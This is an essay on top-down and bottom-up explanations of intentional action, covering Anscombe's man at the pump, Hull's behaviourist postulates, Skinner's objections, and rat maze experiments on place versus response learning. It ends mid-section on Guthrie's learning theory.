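# Top-down and bottom-up explanation of intentional action

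## Actions, movements and what counts as behaviour

Intentional actions are things people do for reasons, such as voting, paying a bill or pumping water. A top-down explanation starts from the action itself, or from the beliefs, desires and intentions behind it, and may then work down to their parts. A bottom-up explanation starts from bodily movements, events in the nervous system or, for an artificial neural network, the network's components, and builds up to the action. When a woman at a meeting raises her arm to vote, her friends will explain it top-down, by saying that she wanted the motion to pass and believed a raised hand would count in its favour. A physiologist can explain the same event bottom-up, by describing the signals that ran down her motor nerves and the muscles that contracted in her shoulder.

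Top-down and bottom-up explanations of an action may both be true, and the dispute is about what a scientific explanation requires. One view is that it must cite things that are not themselves behaviour, such as nerve signals or movements described without mentioning purpose. Another is that explaining action by beliefs and desires is already good science. Much depends on what "action", "behaviour" and "top-down" mean, since each word has several uses.

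An action is something an agent does rather than something that happens to it. In *Mentalism and the Explanation of Behaviour*, the British philosopher U. T. Place (1973) proposed a grammatical test in which a verb stands for an action if it can answer the question "What is X doing?" "Shopping" passes this test, but "knowing", "believing", "wanting" and "intending" do not. Place thought that all verbs that pass can refer to an agent's bringing about a change, maintaining a state of affairs, or preventing an event. He accepted that, by this test, a stone that breaks a window also acts. Intentional action is narrower because the agent must act for a reason.

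### The man at the pump

The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Somebody else has contaminated the source with a poison whose effects nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The house belongs to party chiefs who control a great state, are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner expects better men to take power once the chiefs are dead, and has told the man at the pump about the poison and the plan. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract and relax, and substances form in his nerve fibres. The shadow of his arm on a rockery looks like a face from one position, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what the man is doing.

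An action can have many true descriptions, and it is intentional under only some of them. Anscombe's criterion is that an action is intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who says he knocked a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump has given a cause, not a reason for acting. Someone who says he killed a man because that man had killed his father has given a reason, even though it lies in the past, as the face does. The question still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason", but not if it is "I was not aware I was doing that".

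In *Anscombe's Intention*, an online teaching essay from God and the Good Life, Julia French, Paul Blaschko and Justin Christy imagine asking the man at the pump why he is poisoning the people in the house. He answers that he wants to bring good men into power. Asked why he is contracting certain muscles or tapping out that rhythm, he says he didn't realise he was. So the poisoning is intentional and the muscle contraction is not, although there is only one man moving one arm.

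Knowing that one is doing something is not enough to make it intentional. Anscombe considered a variant in which the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. His reply gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so by her criterion the poisoning is not intentional. She saw that it also raises the awkward question of whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by announcing them.

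The intentional descriptions stand in an order. The man moves his arm in order to pump, pumps in order to replenish the water supply, and replenishes it in order to poison the household. Each description gives the intention with which he does the thing described before it, and the last gives an intention for the whole series. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out that an answer to "Why?" is therefore often a further description of the same action. Anscombe held that the word "intentional" relates to a form of description of events, not to an extra feature attached to the action at the time. In her view, it is a mistake to look for the real intention in some inner occurrence that sets the arm moving.

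Place took seriously the question of whether the man does one thing or several, using a version of the case in which he kills the household inadvertently. If pumping and killing are the same event, whatever is true of one must be true of the other. Yet the pumping stops long before anybody dies, and the deaths have causes that the pumping lacks, such as the household's drinking the water. Place responded by distinguishing the event in which the household dies from the man's action in killing them. The event lasts until the poison has killed them, while the action lasts only as long as he is at the pump. The action has the same duration, causes and effects as the pumping because it is the pumping.

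Place also followed the series in the other direction, by asking "How?" The man killed them by pumping, pumped by moving the handle, and moved the handle by moving his arm. The philosopher Arthur Danto called the point where such answers run out a "basic action". Common-sense answers stop at the gross movement of the body. A physiologist can go on to the muscles and then to a pattern of activity in the pyramidal tract, the bundle of nerve fibres that carries motor commands down from the brain. But Place argued that at that stage the physiologist has moved from redescribing the action to dividing it into components. The firing of the nerves is one component, and a complete account of the action would need all the components, their arrangement, and the immediate effect on the world outside the man's skin.

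### Thin and thick behaviour

"Behaviour" can mean any bodily movement (the thin sense) or what someone is doing (the thick sense). The spasm that sometimes jolts a person falling asleep, one of Anscombe's examples, is behaviour only in the thin sense. A king who lets a condemned man die by withholding mercy, a case Place discussed, has done something in the thick sense, though he may not have moved.

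A colourless movement is a bodily movement described only physically, with no mention of purpose, meaning or result, for example that the arm rose through so many degrees in so many tenths of a second. The label comes from the psychologist Clark Hull, who granted in 1936 that the behaviour of organisms is purposive and hoped to derive it from such movements. Colourless movements are behaviour only in the thin sense. Neural events are behaviour in neither sense, since a signal in a nerve is neither a movement of the body nor something the woman at the meeting does. Intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, are not behaviour in either sense. "Believing that the motion will pass" does not answer the question of what she is doing. Even if a belief is a disposition to behave in certain ways, it is not behaviour, because a disposition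 is not an instance of what it disposes to, just as a glass can be fragile for years without breaking.

| Example | Behaviour in the thin sense? | Behaviour in the thick sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A spasm on falling asleep | Yes | No |
| The arm's rising, described only physically | Yes | No |
| Raising an arm to vote | Yes | Yes |
| The king's withholding mercy | No | Yes |
| A signal in a motor nerve | No | No |
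| Wanting the motion to pass | No | No |

The demand that an explanation of behaviour cite something other than behaviour depends on the sense of the word. Suppose a psychologist explains a vote by a long chain of colourless movements. She meets the demand if "behaviour" is used in the thick sense, which covers actions such as voting. In the thin sense, the movements are themselves behaviour, so she would have to cite the nervous system or the mind instead.

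In either sense, though, an explanation by beliefs and desires meets the demand to cite something other than behaviour as well as one by neurons does. Ruling out beliefs and desires requires a further premise, that the explanation must go *below* behaviour, to things describable without purpose or meaning. That premise is not part of the demand and needs its own argument.

### One action, many movements

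If you learn something that another person ought to know, you may reach for the telephone, or put on your hat and coat and walk out to find them. The movements look nothing alike, but Thurstone (1923) argued in *The Stimulus-Response Fallacy in Psychology* that the two actions would have been identical at some point in their mental antecedents. This is an example of multiple realisation, in which the same higher-level state or action occurs through different lower-level states or movements.

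Philosophers have mostly discussed multiple realisability in relation to mental states and brains. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as an example. Humans have memories because of the hippocampus, bees have them because of very different structures called mushroom bodies, and a silicon implant might one day provide memory without neurons. Water is a contrasting case, since all water is H2O and all H2O is water. Hilary Putnam introduced the argument in the 1960s using hunger and pain, which he thought mammals, reptiles and molluscs could share without sharing a kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a more radical version, in which a single nervous system realises the same mental state through different physical states at different times.

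The argument against reduction starts from the premise that psychological kinds have many different physical realisers. A kind with many different realisers is not identical with any of them. But to explain a psychological kind reductively, one must identify it with a physical kind. If these premises are right, no one can explain psychological kinds reductively, and psychology keeps its own subject matter however far neuroscience advances.

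Each premise has its critics. Some deny that reduction requires identification. Others suspect that the different realisers share some physical property. More recently, critics have challenged the claim that multiple realisation is widespread, and this debate draws on experimental evidence. Researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent, so a different part of the brain seemed to realise sight. But Lawrence Shapiro replied that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. If so, their capacity was not quite the same as normal sight, and its realiser was not entirely different. Polger, one of the sceptics, reports that antireductionism is still the mainstream view.

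It is also hard to say how much two actions must share to count as the same. Place imagined a man who accidentally spills a bottle of ink over a floor and, many years later, lays a blue carpet. Both times he makes a floor blue, but hardly anyone would say that he did the same thing twice. Besides a shared result, Place required either similar causes or evidence that the consequences of the earlier act had influenced the later one.

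The argument also concerns kinds of action rather than particular actions. Perhaps no single neural pattern corresponds to voting in general, but this woman's vote on this evening involved one particular set of nerve signals, and a physiologist could cite them to explain it without contradicting the argument.

### What "top-down" and "bottom-up" can mean

Psychologists and neuroscientists use "top-down" and "bottom-up" everywhere but rarely define them, a complaint Rauss and Pourtois (2013) made in *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) distinguished two uses of the terms, one for models of the mind and the other for research methods.

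In models, "top-down" and "bottom-up" usually describe how information flows during processing. Information travels bottom-up from the senses, and stored knowledge contributes top-down to what a listener hears. Dennett gave an example of a model with too much top-down influence, a speech-understanding program that its developers had connected to a chess program and demonstrated to Pentagon officials. When a general cleared his throat at the microphone, the computer registered "Pawn to King-4".

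As a label for methods, "top-down" concerns the order of inquiry. Harnad (1996), in *Re: Forward vs. Reverse Engineering*, wrote that one can study how the mind works and go down from there to the brain, or start with the brain and go up. He compared them to crews boring a tunnel from opposite sides of a mountain, who cannot be sure of meeting. David Marr, who studied vision, thought it hopeless to start from neurons. He argued that a researcher should first specify the task that the neural machinery performs, then a procedure for performing it, and only then the physical details. Dennett sympathized with this approach but saw a weakness in it, because evolution does not set goals in advance and tends to produce parts with several functions at once, which a researcher working down from a neat specification may never find.

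Two other uses are easy to confuse with these. One concerns the direction of causal influence, for example whether a decision moves the muscles, or whether higher brain areas affect lower ones. The other concerns the vocabulary of the explanans, which is whatever one cites to explain something (the explanandum). An explanation of the vote in terms of wanting and believing is top-down in its vocabulary, and one in terms of motor neurons is bottom-up.

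The two senses of "top-down" and "bottom-up" that matter for the dispute about action are the order of inquiry and the vocabulary of the explanans. An explanation can be top-down in one sense and bottom-up in the other. Dennett described a method for artificial intelligence in which the designer begins with what an agent ought to know, believe and want, divides the agent into teams of simpler and stupider sub-agents, and continues until machines can replace them all. The inquiry is top-down throughout, but the final explanation no longer uses the vocabulary of belief and desire. The direction of information flow is separate from both. A neuroscientist can hold that expectation shapes nearly everything people hear and still describe the whole process in terms of cells.

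### Explaining an act and explaining a capacity

"Why did she vote for the motion?" asks about a particular act, while "How can anyone vote, or do anything for a reason?" asks about a standing ability. Her wanting the motion to pass is a reasonable explanation of the act but a poor one of the ability, because acting on what one wants is the ability in question. A complete account in terms of Dennett's teams of sub-agents might explain how people manage to act on their beliefs at all, but still leave open why this woman voted yes when the man beside her voted no. Someone could consistently demand a neural explanation of the ability and accept an explanation of the act in terms of beliefs and desires.

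Given those distinctions, we can test three views about what a scientific explanation of action must do. The first is that it must go below behaviour, to colourless movements or neural events. The second is that it must cite intentional states, because without them we cannot say what the woman did, let alone why. The third is that it does not have to do either.

The pump example makes that last position seem less odd. We can explain why the man is moving his arm up and down by saying that he is pumping water. This explains one description of his behaviour by a wider one, without mentioning nerves, muscles, beliefs or desires. Those who think intentional states are indispensable will object that the explanation is informative only because the hearer assumes that the man knows what he is doing and wants to do it. Those who hold that reasons are causes will add that his wanting to do it must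 have helped to move the arm. Anscombe would have disagreed with at least part of this, since on her account the word "intentional" does not refer to an extra item that an explanation could leave out.

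## The argument for starting from colourless movements

When a friend explains the woman's vote by saying that she wanted the motion to pass, a sceptic can ask how the friend knows what she wanted. If the only evidence is that she raised her arm, the explanation seems to go in a circle. Those who think that psychology must go below behaviour can build a general argument on this complaint:

1. An explanation illuminates only if what it cites does not presuppose what it explains.
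2. We identify beliefs, desires and other intentional states through the actions we use them to explain.
3. We can describe movements and neural events without mentioning purpose.
4. So psychology illuminates action only by citing movements and neural events.

The word "only" in the conclusion goes beyond the premises. They give reasons to distrust beliefs and desires and to think movements and neural events safer. But a psychologist might cite other things, such as the circumstances in which a person acts.

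Clark Hull tried to carry out the programme this argument recommends. In *Principles of behavior*, Hull (1943) held that a theory of even seemingly purposive behaviour should begin with "colorless movement" and impulses from the sense organs, and build up to adaptive action. He had already published a small working model of such a theory in a presidential address to the American Psychological Association.

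### Hull's system

Hull (1937) offered his address, *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, as an example of scientific method. It begins with a disagreement between the psychologist Albert Weiss and the physicist Arthur Eddington. Weiss compared purposive behaviour to the journey of a raindrop. A drop may fall from leaf to leaf, sink into the soil and pass through a brook and a river, but virtually every drop eventually reaches the ocean. We could call reaching the ocean the drop's purpose, and we would mean only that it gets there. Weiss thought human behaviour was a more complicated case of the same thing. Eddington thought physics might lead us to a machine that responds to its surroundings by reflexes, but never to "rational man morally responsible".

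Hull noticed that Weiss and Eddington disagreed about where a successful theory of behaviour could start, not about any observation. Neither had produced such a theory. Hull asked both sides for explicit postulates, definitions of the key terms, and theorems that follow strictly from the postulates and agree with the facts. Until a theory met these requirements, no one could check whether its postulates were physical or mental.

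By this standard, Weiss's comparison proves little. Water that falls into a hollow may slosh back and forth and gradually come to rest, much as an animal tries and fails several times and then gives up. But Hull would treat the two as essentially alike only if both followed from the same postulates by the same reasoning.

His own system has six postulates:

1. A stimulus leaves a trace in the nervous system, which fades gradually.
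2. Suppose a reaction repeatedly coincides with such a trace while a drive such as hunger is active, and close in time to a "reinforcing state of affairs". The trace then acquires the power to evoke the reaction.
3. A characteristic combination of stimulus and reaction marks each reinforcing state of affairs. Observation has to settle which combination goes with which drive.
4. A learned reaction weakens if no reinforcement follows it or if something blocks it. Other reactions active around that time weaken too.
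5. Learning and unlearning both fade with time, though part of each is permanent.
6. Every reaction produces a more or less characteristic internal stimulus.

None of these postulates mentions wanting, expecting or trying. Yet Hull derived thirteen theorems from them, which state that organisms can repeat their mistakes, vary their behaviour while the situation stays the same, give up, flee from danger before it arrives, and strive for goals. He admitted that none of the theorems accounted for Eddington's morally responsible man.

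### How a rat comes to strive

Theorem XII is about striving. A rat, for example, might have learned two routes from the same starting point to the same food. It prefers one, but its tendency to take the other is also fairly strong. Hull set out to prove that if the preferred route is blocked, the rat will switch to the other, and that in doing so it strives for the food.

The proof uses a part of eating that can happen without food. UTEP's *Clark Hull*, a university teaching page, explains that after a number of trials a rat begins to salivate or chew before it gets to the food. Hull called this a fractional anticipatory goal reaction. The derivation then runs as follows:

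1. Hunger acts on the rat throughout each run, including the moment when it eats. By the second postulate, hunger comes to evoke eating, and with it the part of eating that needs no food.
2. Because the hunger lasts for the whole run, the rat salivates or makes small chewing movements all the way along.
3. These movements produce an internal stimulus, which coincides with every step towards the food. Reinforcement follows, so this stimulus comes to evoke each of the steps. The rat has learned both routes, so the stimulus comes to evoke the steps of both.
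4. When an obstacle blocks the preferred route, the fourth postulate implies that the tendency to take it weakens, if necessary to zero.
5. The tendency to take the other route is now the stronger one, so the rat takes it and eats.

Hull called the anticipatory reaction "intent". He defined striving as behaviour in which an organism, after frustration, tries different sequences of acts, all directed by the same intent to the same reinforcing state. The rat's switch meets this definition of striving.

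However, the chewing does not help cause this switch. Hull derived the switch from the last two steps alone, in which a weaker habit takes over once a stronger one has faded. He needed the chewing so that the switch would satisfy his definition of striving. Someone who doubts that Hull's "intent" is what we ordinarily mean by an intention can accept the whole proof and still deny that it has anything to do with purpose.

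The anticipatory reaction matters more in Theorem XIII. There the animal reaches its goal in a completely new situation with the movements of one of two familiar routes. If something then blocks those movements, the animal may switch to the movements of the other route, which it has never made in that place. The internal stimulus from the anticipatory reaction connects the new place to the old habit. Hull considered this a low but genuine form of insight.

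Both theorems require the second habit to be strong enough to survive the failure of the first. If the blocked rat lay down instead, Hull could say that the second habit had been too weak, and Theorem VI predicts that animals with a weak second habit will give up. So the system is compatible with both a rat that perseveres and one that quits, unless someone can measure the strengths of the habits beforehand. Hull was still working on this problem in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, where he wrote that writing down the blank form of an equation is simple, but that finding the actual function and the approximate values of its constants takes careful planning and some skill.

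### Foresight as a habit that runs ahead

Purposive behaviour also seems to involve the future. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), Hull took up the old puzzle of how an organism can react to an event that has not happened and so cannot be a stimulus.

Suppose an animal repeatedly hears a twig snap, sees the grass move and then feels a bite, from which it flees. At first its reactions follow one another only because the outer events do. But each reaction also produces an internal stimulus, such as the feeling of the animal's own movement, and that stimulus is present when the next outer event occurs. Hull relied on a principle he called redintegration, which holds that each stimulus present when a response occurs tends to acquire the power to evoke that response by itself. So the feeling of the first reaction comes to evoke the second, and the feeling of the second to evoke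 the third. After enough repetitions, the snap of a twig can set off the whole series of reactions even if nothing else happens. The animal then carries what Hull called "a kind of replica" of that part of the world.

The replica can also run faster than the original. Hull cited evidence that conditioned reactions tend to speed up. If they do, the flight at the end of the series may come before the bite. The animal is then reacting to an internal substitute that already exists, so the future bite does not cause the flight.

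The reactions in the middle of the series help save the animal only by evoking the next one. Hull called them "pure stimulus acts". To show that people perform them too, he suggested asking someone how they button a coat with one hand and what the last movement is. People often cannot say until their hand has gone through the motions, usually on a smaller scale. Hull thought that such reduced acts were a rudimentary kind of thought. He cited the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who let cats out of a box only when they licked or scratched themselves. After long training, the scratch had shrunk to a quick wave of the paw.

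For Hull, purpose was a stimulus that persists throughout a series of acts, typically something like hunger cramps. Because it is present at every step, it becomes connected to every reaction in the series, perhaps most strongly to the last. In his example, which used invented numbers, the feeling of the previous act pulls towards the next reaction at the second step with a strength of two units, and the persisting stimulus adds two more, making four. The persisting stimulus pulls towards the final reaction with a strength of five, so the animal skips straight to the end. Hull compared this to a person who has worked out 49 × 67 on paper and, when asked again soon afterwards, says 3,283 without repeating the calculation.

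This account removes the mystery about time, since it doesn't require an effect to come before its cause. It works best for dangers of a kind the animal has already met. But the woman who votes to change a rule may be acting to bring about a state of affairs that has never existed, so no past sequence of events ended in it. Hull would have to show that she puts the new case together from old habits, as the animal in Theorem XIII does on a much smaller scale.

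### Must an explanation avoid what it explains?

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree is asked why opium puts people to sleep, and he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep. This is a joke because the answer only restates what he was asked to explain. But suppose a man falls asleep at a concert and his wife wonders whether to blame the music or his cough medicine. Learning that the medicine has a dormitive virtue would help her, even though a chemist would learn nothing from this about how the medicine works.

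Explanations by beliefs and desires can be useful in the same way. Learning that the woman wanted the motion to pass is informative, because she might have raised her arm to stretch, or voted only to please the man beside her. An account of the capacity to act on wants risks being circular, but explaining one vote does not require such an account.

Hull was interested in the capacity. He thought that consciousness, which others offered as the solution, "appears to be itself a problem needing solution". He could also answer that explanations of single acts depend on an explanation of the capacity. The woman's want explains her vote only if people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, and that tendency needs explaining too. This is a good reason for psychologists to look below belief and desire eventually. But it doesn't mean that the explanation of her vote fails until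 they have finished, since people correctly explained fires by lightning long before anyone knew what lightning was.

Hull's own postulates can look circular. He defined a reinforcing state of affairs as one that gives the trace of a stimulus the power to evoke a reaction. If a psychologist says that a rat learned its route because food was reinforcing, she may seem to be saying only that it learned because something made it learn. Hull's third postulate, that each reinforcing state has an observable mark, protects him from this charge. Once a researcher has seen that eating strengthens one habit in a hungry rat, she can predict that it will strengthen another.

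### Do we know wants only through the actions they explain?

Anyone who explains actions by wants can give a similar defence. The woman may have told friends last week that she supported the motion, or spent an evening telephoning other members. These are also actions, but they are separate from her vote, so we can learn from them what she wants and use that to explain why she voted as she did.

Hull thought that science in general could escape circularity in the same way. He accepted that researchers often choose their postulates to fit facts they already know, which he considered legitimate but circular. The circularity disappears when the postulates yield a new prediction that turns out to be true. Copernicus could not have chosen his postulates to fit the moon-like phases of Venus, because nobody yet had a telescope to see them. So when Galileo later saw the phases, his observation gave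 the Copernican system support that was not circular.

Hull applied this method to mental postulates too. He wrote that there was no reason to exclude consciousness from a theory of behaviour if someone could derive the facts from it, and he invited his critics to try. He complained that they had tried for several centuries without producing even a small system. The position in the address is more cautious than the argument from circularity, which, if accepted, rules out explanations by beliefs and desires whether or not anyone can derive the facts from them.

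On a stronger version of the premise, wants and actions are connected by meaning. Perhaps part of what it *is* to want a motion to pass is to be inclined to vote for it, however much other evidence we have. Donald Davidson answered that a cause can still be a cause when we describe it in terms of its effect. Hull could answer that psychologists should avoid the problem by citing things whose descriptions have no such connection. Salivating and chewing, for example, are movements that an observer could record in a rat that never reached any food.

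But Hull thought that pure stimulus acts tend to shrink, and he called it conceivable, though hardly probable, that they shrink to nothing and leave only a vestige in the nervous system. A psychologist who could not detect any chewing would have to infer the "intent" from the behaviour it is meant to explain, so the argument's objection to wants would apply to it too. A physiologist might find the vestige one day, but until then Hull's "intent" would be no easier to identify independently than an ordinary intent.

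### What counts as a stimulus?

We can almost certainly describe a movement without mentioning purpose, but psychologists may not be able to generalise about behaviour in those terms. Several critics have argued that when behaviourists use the words "stimulus" and "response", they rely on what the situation means to the organism.

The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn was one of these critics. *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action* (Ayers, 1984) set out his objections and then tried to answer them. Hamlyn distinguished a response to a physical event from a response to a situation as the subject sees it, and a movement that a stimulus causes from one that the subject makes in the light of a situation. Behaviourists speak of "stimulus generalisation" when an animal trained with one stimulus responds in the same way to a similar one. Hamlyn replied that what generalises is how the animal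 perceives its situation. Similarly, an animal that presses a lever for food has no reason to go on pressing unless it sees that the lever produces food and wants the food. In Hamlyn's view, a mechanism in the animal's nervous system would be necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient.

Ayers reports a related complaint from the psychologist Sigmund Koch that behaviourists used the word "response" sometimes for a physical movement and sometimes for something larger. In many experiments, a press of a bar counts as a response whichever paw the rat uses, so the experimenter is already counting results rather than movements.

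The linguist Noam Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, made a similar criticism of behaviourist accounts of speech. He later said he had meant the review to criticise behaviourist speculation about higher mental processes in general. According to lecture notes from HBCSE, an Indian centre for science education, he argued that "stimulus" has a fairly definite meaning in restricted experiments on animals, but that people often use the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" when neither the man nor the city is present. A behaviourist can reply that the stimulus was something else, perhaps a headline or a remark about the Cold War. But if the only reason for choosing the headline is that the speaker went on to say "Eisenhower", the behaviourist has used the meaning of the response to find its stimulus, which is the circularity that starting from colourless movements was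 supposed to avoid.

Hull had part of an answer in 1930. In his theory, an organism always responds to an outer event in combination with internal stimuli, and he admitted that these stimuli bring "an element of subjectivity" into reactions that seem to come purely from the external world. Two rats in the same maze may behave differently because one is hungry and the other is not. For Hull, how a rat "sees" the lever would be a matter of which internal stimuli accompany the sight of it, including those from anticipatory chewing. He could therefore agree with Hamlyn that the animal's view of its situation matters and still insist on describing that view physically.

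This is a reasonable research plan, and fairly convincing for hunger. For speech it was mostly unfulfilled, because nobody had listed the internal stimuli that lead one person to say "Moscow" and another to say nothing. Ayers thought that behaviourist explanation was correct but limited, and that explanations by conditioning and by intention are compatible because they suit different questions. If he is right, Hamlyn's objection does not show that behaviourists explain nothing, but the claim that *only* colourless movements and neural events help explain action is false.

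### Skinner's objection from within behaviourism

B. F. Skinner was as suspicious of beliefs and desires as Hull was, but he rejected the conclusion of the argument. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) used "theory" for any explanation that accounts for an observed fact by events of another kind, which need their own vocabulary and, if anyone can measure them, their own units. These could be events in the nervous system, mental events such as expectations, or events in a "conceptual" system of postulated quantities. He did not deny that such events might exist or that other sciences could study them, but he questioned whether a science of behaviour needed them.

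Skinner objected that such explanations postpone the work of explaining behaviour. If we say that an animal acts as it does because it expects food, we have to explain the expectation, which is at least as complex as the behaviour and probably harder to study. The same is true if we cite a change in its synapses. Meanwhile, we may stop looking for the conditions an experimenter can vary, such as how long the animal has gone without food or which of its responses bring food.

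Skinner's example was choice in pigeons. He gave the birds two keys to peck and arranged for pecks at only one of them to bring food from time to time. The birds came to peck that key much more, and when he switched the food to the other key, their pecking moved there too. Their total rate of pecking hardly changed. Skinner concluded that the food had changed their tendency to move from one key to the other, rather than their tendency to peck. He could measure the tendency to switch keys without supposing, as people usually do when they speak of choice, that an inner event came before the behaviour.

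The experiment shows that a psychologist can discover an orderly fact about choice without a theory in Skinner's sense. He said that his examples did not prove theories unnecessary. But if they are explanations at all, they are a counterexample to the conclusion that psychology can explain action only from the bottom up. He cited the pigeons' circumstances rather than their desires or neurons, a possibility that the original argument overlooked.

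Skinner's ban covers much of Hull's system, including the traces in the nervous system and the strengths of the tendencies. It might not cover the anticipatory chewing, because Skinner accepted in a footnote that an explanation may cite stimulation from an animal's own behaviour, even if the experimenter has trouble specifying it.

Hull had already given a reason for going further. He thought that theories lead researchers to experiments they might otherwise put off indefinitely. His example was Theorem VI, which predicts that an animal can give up even though it has a good response available, because repeated failure with one response weakens the other. No one had yet tested this. Skinner replied that most theories fail, and that much of the research associated with them is lost too. Hull was willing to take that risk. In a passage from *Principles of Behavior* quoted in the encyclopedia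 entry *Hull, Clark L*, he wrote that a clear formulation leads to the truth sooner than a vague one, even if it later proves wrong.

Most psychologists eventually followed neither of them. The British Psychological Society's *History and philosophy* says that interest in Hull's kind of behaviourism faded after his successor Kenneth Spence died, partly because its ambitions were too Newtonian and its mathematics too daunting, and that cognitive psychology gradually replaced behaviourism.

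## Whether behaviour is organised by movements or by results

A woman can vote by raising her right arm at one meeting and her left arm at the next, so the same action does not require the same movements. If animals and people generally repeat results rather than movements, Hull's plan to start from colourless movements looks less promising, because a law that connects a stimulus with one movement does not cover other movements that produce the same result. Some go further and conclude that we must explain behaviour by what the animal wants and expects.

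Psychologists have tested these ideas by changing the movements an animal needs to get a result, and by changing the result while the movements stay the same.

### Swimming and rolling through a maze

Some early experiments suggested that behaviour is organised by movements. In 1908 Harvey Carr and John Watson changed the lengths of alleys in a maze that their rats had learned. Maier and Schneirla (1935), in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, report that the rats often ran into the end walls of shortened alleys and tended to turn where the junctions used to be in lengthened ones. Watson thought that rats ran mazes mainly by kinaesthesis, the sense of one's own movements. Lashley (1929) quoted a comparison with playing the piano, in which a beginner needs the notes on the page for each movement, but after long practice the sensations from one movement set off the next. Hull's account of the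 animal that flees before the bite relies on the same idea.

Lashley began to doubt it after he and a colleague, McCarthy, damaged the cerebellums of rats that knew a maze. The injuries ruined the rats' balance and coordination, and some rolled through the maze. Yet they kept to the correct route, and even those that Lashley and McCarthy had also blinded entered no blind alleys. Other researchers cut the pathways in rats' spinal cords that carry sensations from the body to the brain, and the rats could still learn and remember mazes.

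Macfarlane (1930) changed the movements without injuring the animals. He taught some rats to swim through a flooded maze and others to run through it on a raised floor, then made them switch. The switch disturbed them briefly, but they still knew the way. Since swimming and running use the legs differently, the rats could not have learned only a chain of muscular contractions.

Rats can learn something like a chain of movements when they have no other cues, but only with great difficulty. Shepard built a maze from identical units, with the same turn required in every unit except one. His rats learned it easily, apparently because different parts of the floor sounded different under their feet. Curtis then laid such a maze on a bed of sand to deaden the sound. Ten rats that had mastered five units in an average of 5.3 trials now needed an average of 72.25 trials for three units, and two of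 them failed to reach the standard in more than 100 trials. When Curtis started the rats from different units, they made the exceptional turn in the third unit from wherever they began, which showed that they had learned a pattern of movement.

A defender of stimulus-response theory can accept all this and say that the rolling rat made the same response as before, turning left at the junction. But "turning left" then covers running, swimming and rolling, which share only where the rat ends up.

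### A place or a turn

Edward Tolman, Hull's chief rival, thought that rats learn how the objects and places around them are related, and use this knowledge to get what they want. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, repeats a student's recollection that Tolman objected to the formula "S-R", for stimulus and response. Tolman wanted to insert an O for "organism" and change the R to a B for "behaviour", because he thought animals perform acts rather than muscle twitches.

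In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested whether rats learn more easily to go to a place or to make a particular turn. They used a maze shaped like a plus sign and started each rat sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. For one group, the food was always in the same place, so a rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the other group, the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that all the rats in the place group reached the standard of ten errorless trials in a row, but only three of the eight in the turning group did so within 72 trials.

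Tolman's former student Hugh Blodgett and his colleague McCutchan obtained the opposite result in 1948. They put the maze in uniform surroundings with one landmark, a reflective disc, and always started the rats from the same arm. They then moved the disc to the other side of the room. Rats using the disc to find the place should have turned the other way, but most made their usual turn. Even following the disc would not have proved Tolman right, because, as Goodman notes, running towards a visible object could be a learned response to a stimulus.

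Blodgett and his colleagues also found a flaw in Tolman's design. Food that stays in the west arm is in a constant place, but it is also always west of the junction. In 1949 they moved the maze around the room to separate place from direction. Rats that had to find a constant place made the most errors, and those that could always run in the same direction made the fewest. Darlene Skinner and colleagues confirmed in 2003 that most rats failed to learn a place when the maze shifted sideways between trials. When the experimenters rotated the maze instead, the rats learned the place as quickly as they learned a turn or a direction, perhaps because they could tell the starting points apart. Whyte tested rats in a water maze and found that, after a sideways shift, they followed a direction or repeated a turn more often than they went to the original place.

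So Tolman's rats may have learned to head west without learning a map of the room. That does not support the view that they learned movements, since heading west from opposite starting points requires opposite turns.

The psychologist Frank Restle concluded in 1957 that rats use whatever relevant cues they have, and are by nature neither place learners nor response learners. According to Goodman, later work has found that restraining a rat or exposing it to the smell of a predator makes it more likely to repeat a turn, while a room full of distinct objects favours learning a place.

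The amount of training also matters. In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to run from one arm of a maze to food in another, which the rats could find either by going to the same place or by making the same turn. After 28 trials they started each rat from the opposite arm and watched which way it went, then repeated the test after another 28 trials. Before each test, they injected some rats with lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly blocks activity in the surrounding tissue, into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain.

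| Treatment before the test | After 28 trials | After 56 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No anaesthetic | Most went to the place | Most repeated the turn |
| Anaesthetic in the hippocampus | No clear preference | Most repeated the turn |
| Anaesthetic in the caudate nucleus | Most went to the place | Most went to the place |

The rats that went back to the place after 56 trials had presumably come to rely on the turn, like the untreated rats, but they had not forgotten where the food was. When the caudate nucleus was inactivated, they used this older knowledge again. A rat can therefore know a place and a turn at once, and the same run to the food can depend on either.

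The order in which rats learn the place and the turn varies more than this experiment suggests. Goodman cites water-maze studies in which rats showed no early preference, or first repeated a turn and later switched to going to the place.

### Cats that rubbed a pole

Edwin Guthrie believed more firmly than Hull that animals learn movements. In the preface to *The Psychology of Learning*, he said he aimed to find out how far association can explain learning. He thought that an animal returning to a situation tends to repeat the last movement it made there, and that success matters only because it takes the animal out of the situation before it can make another movement.

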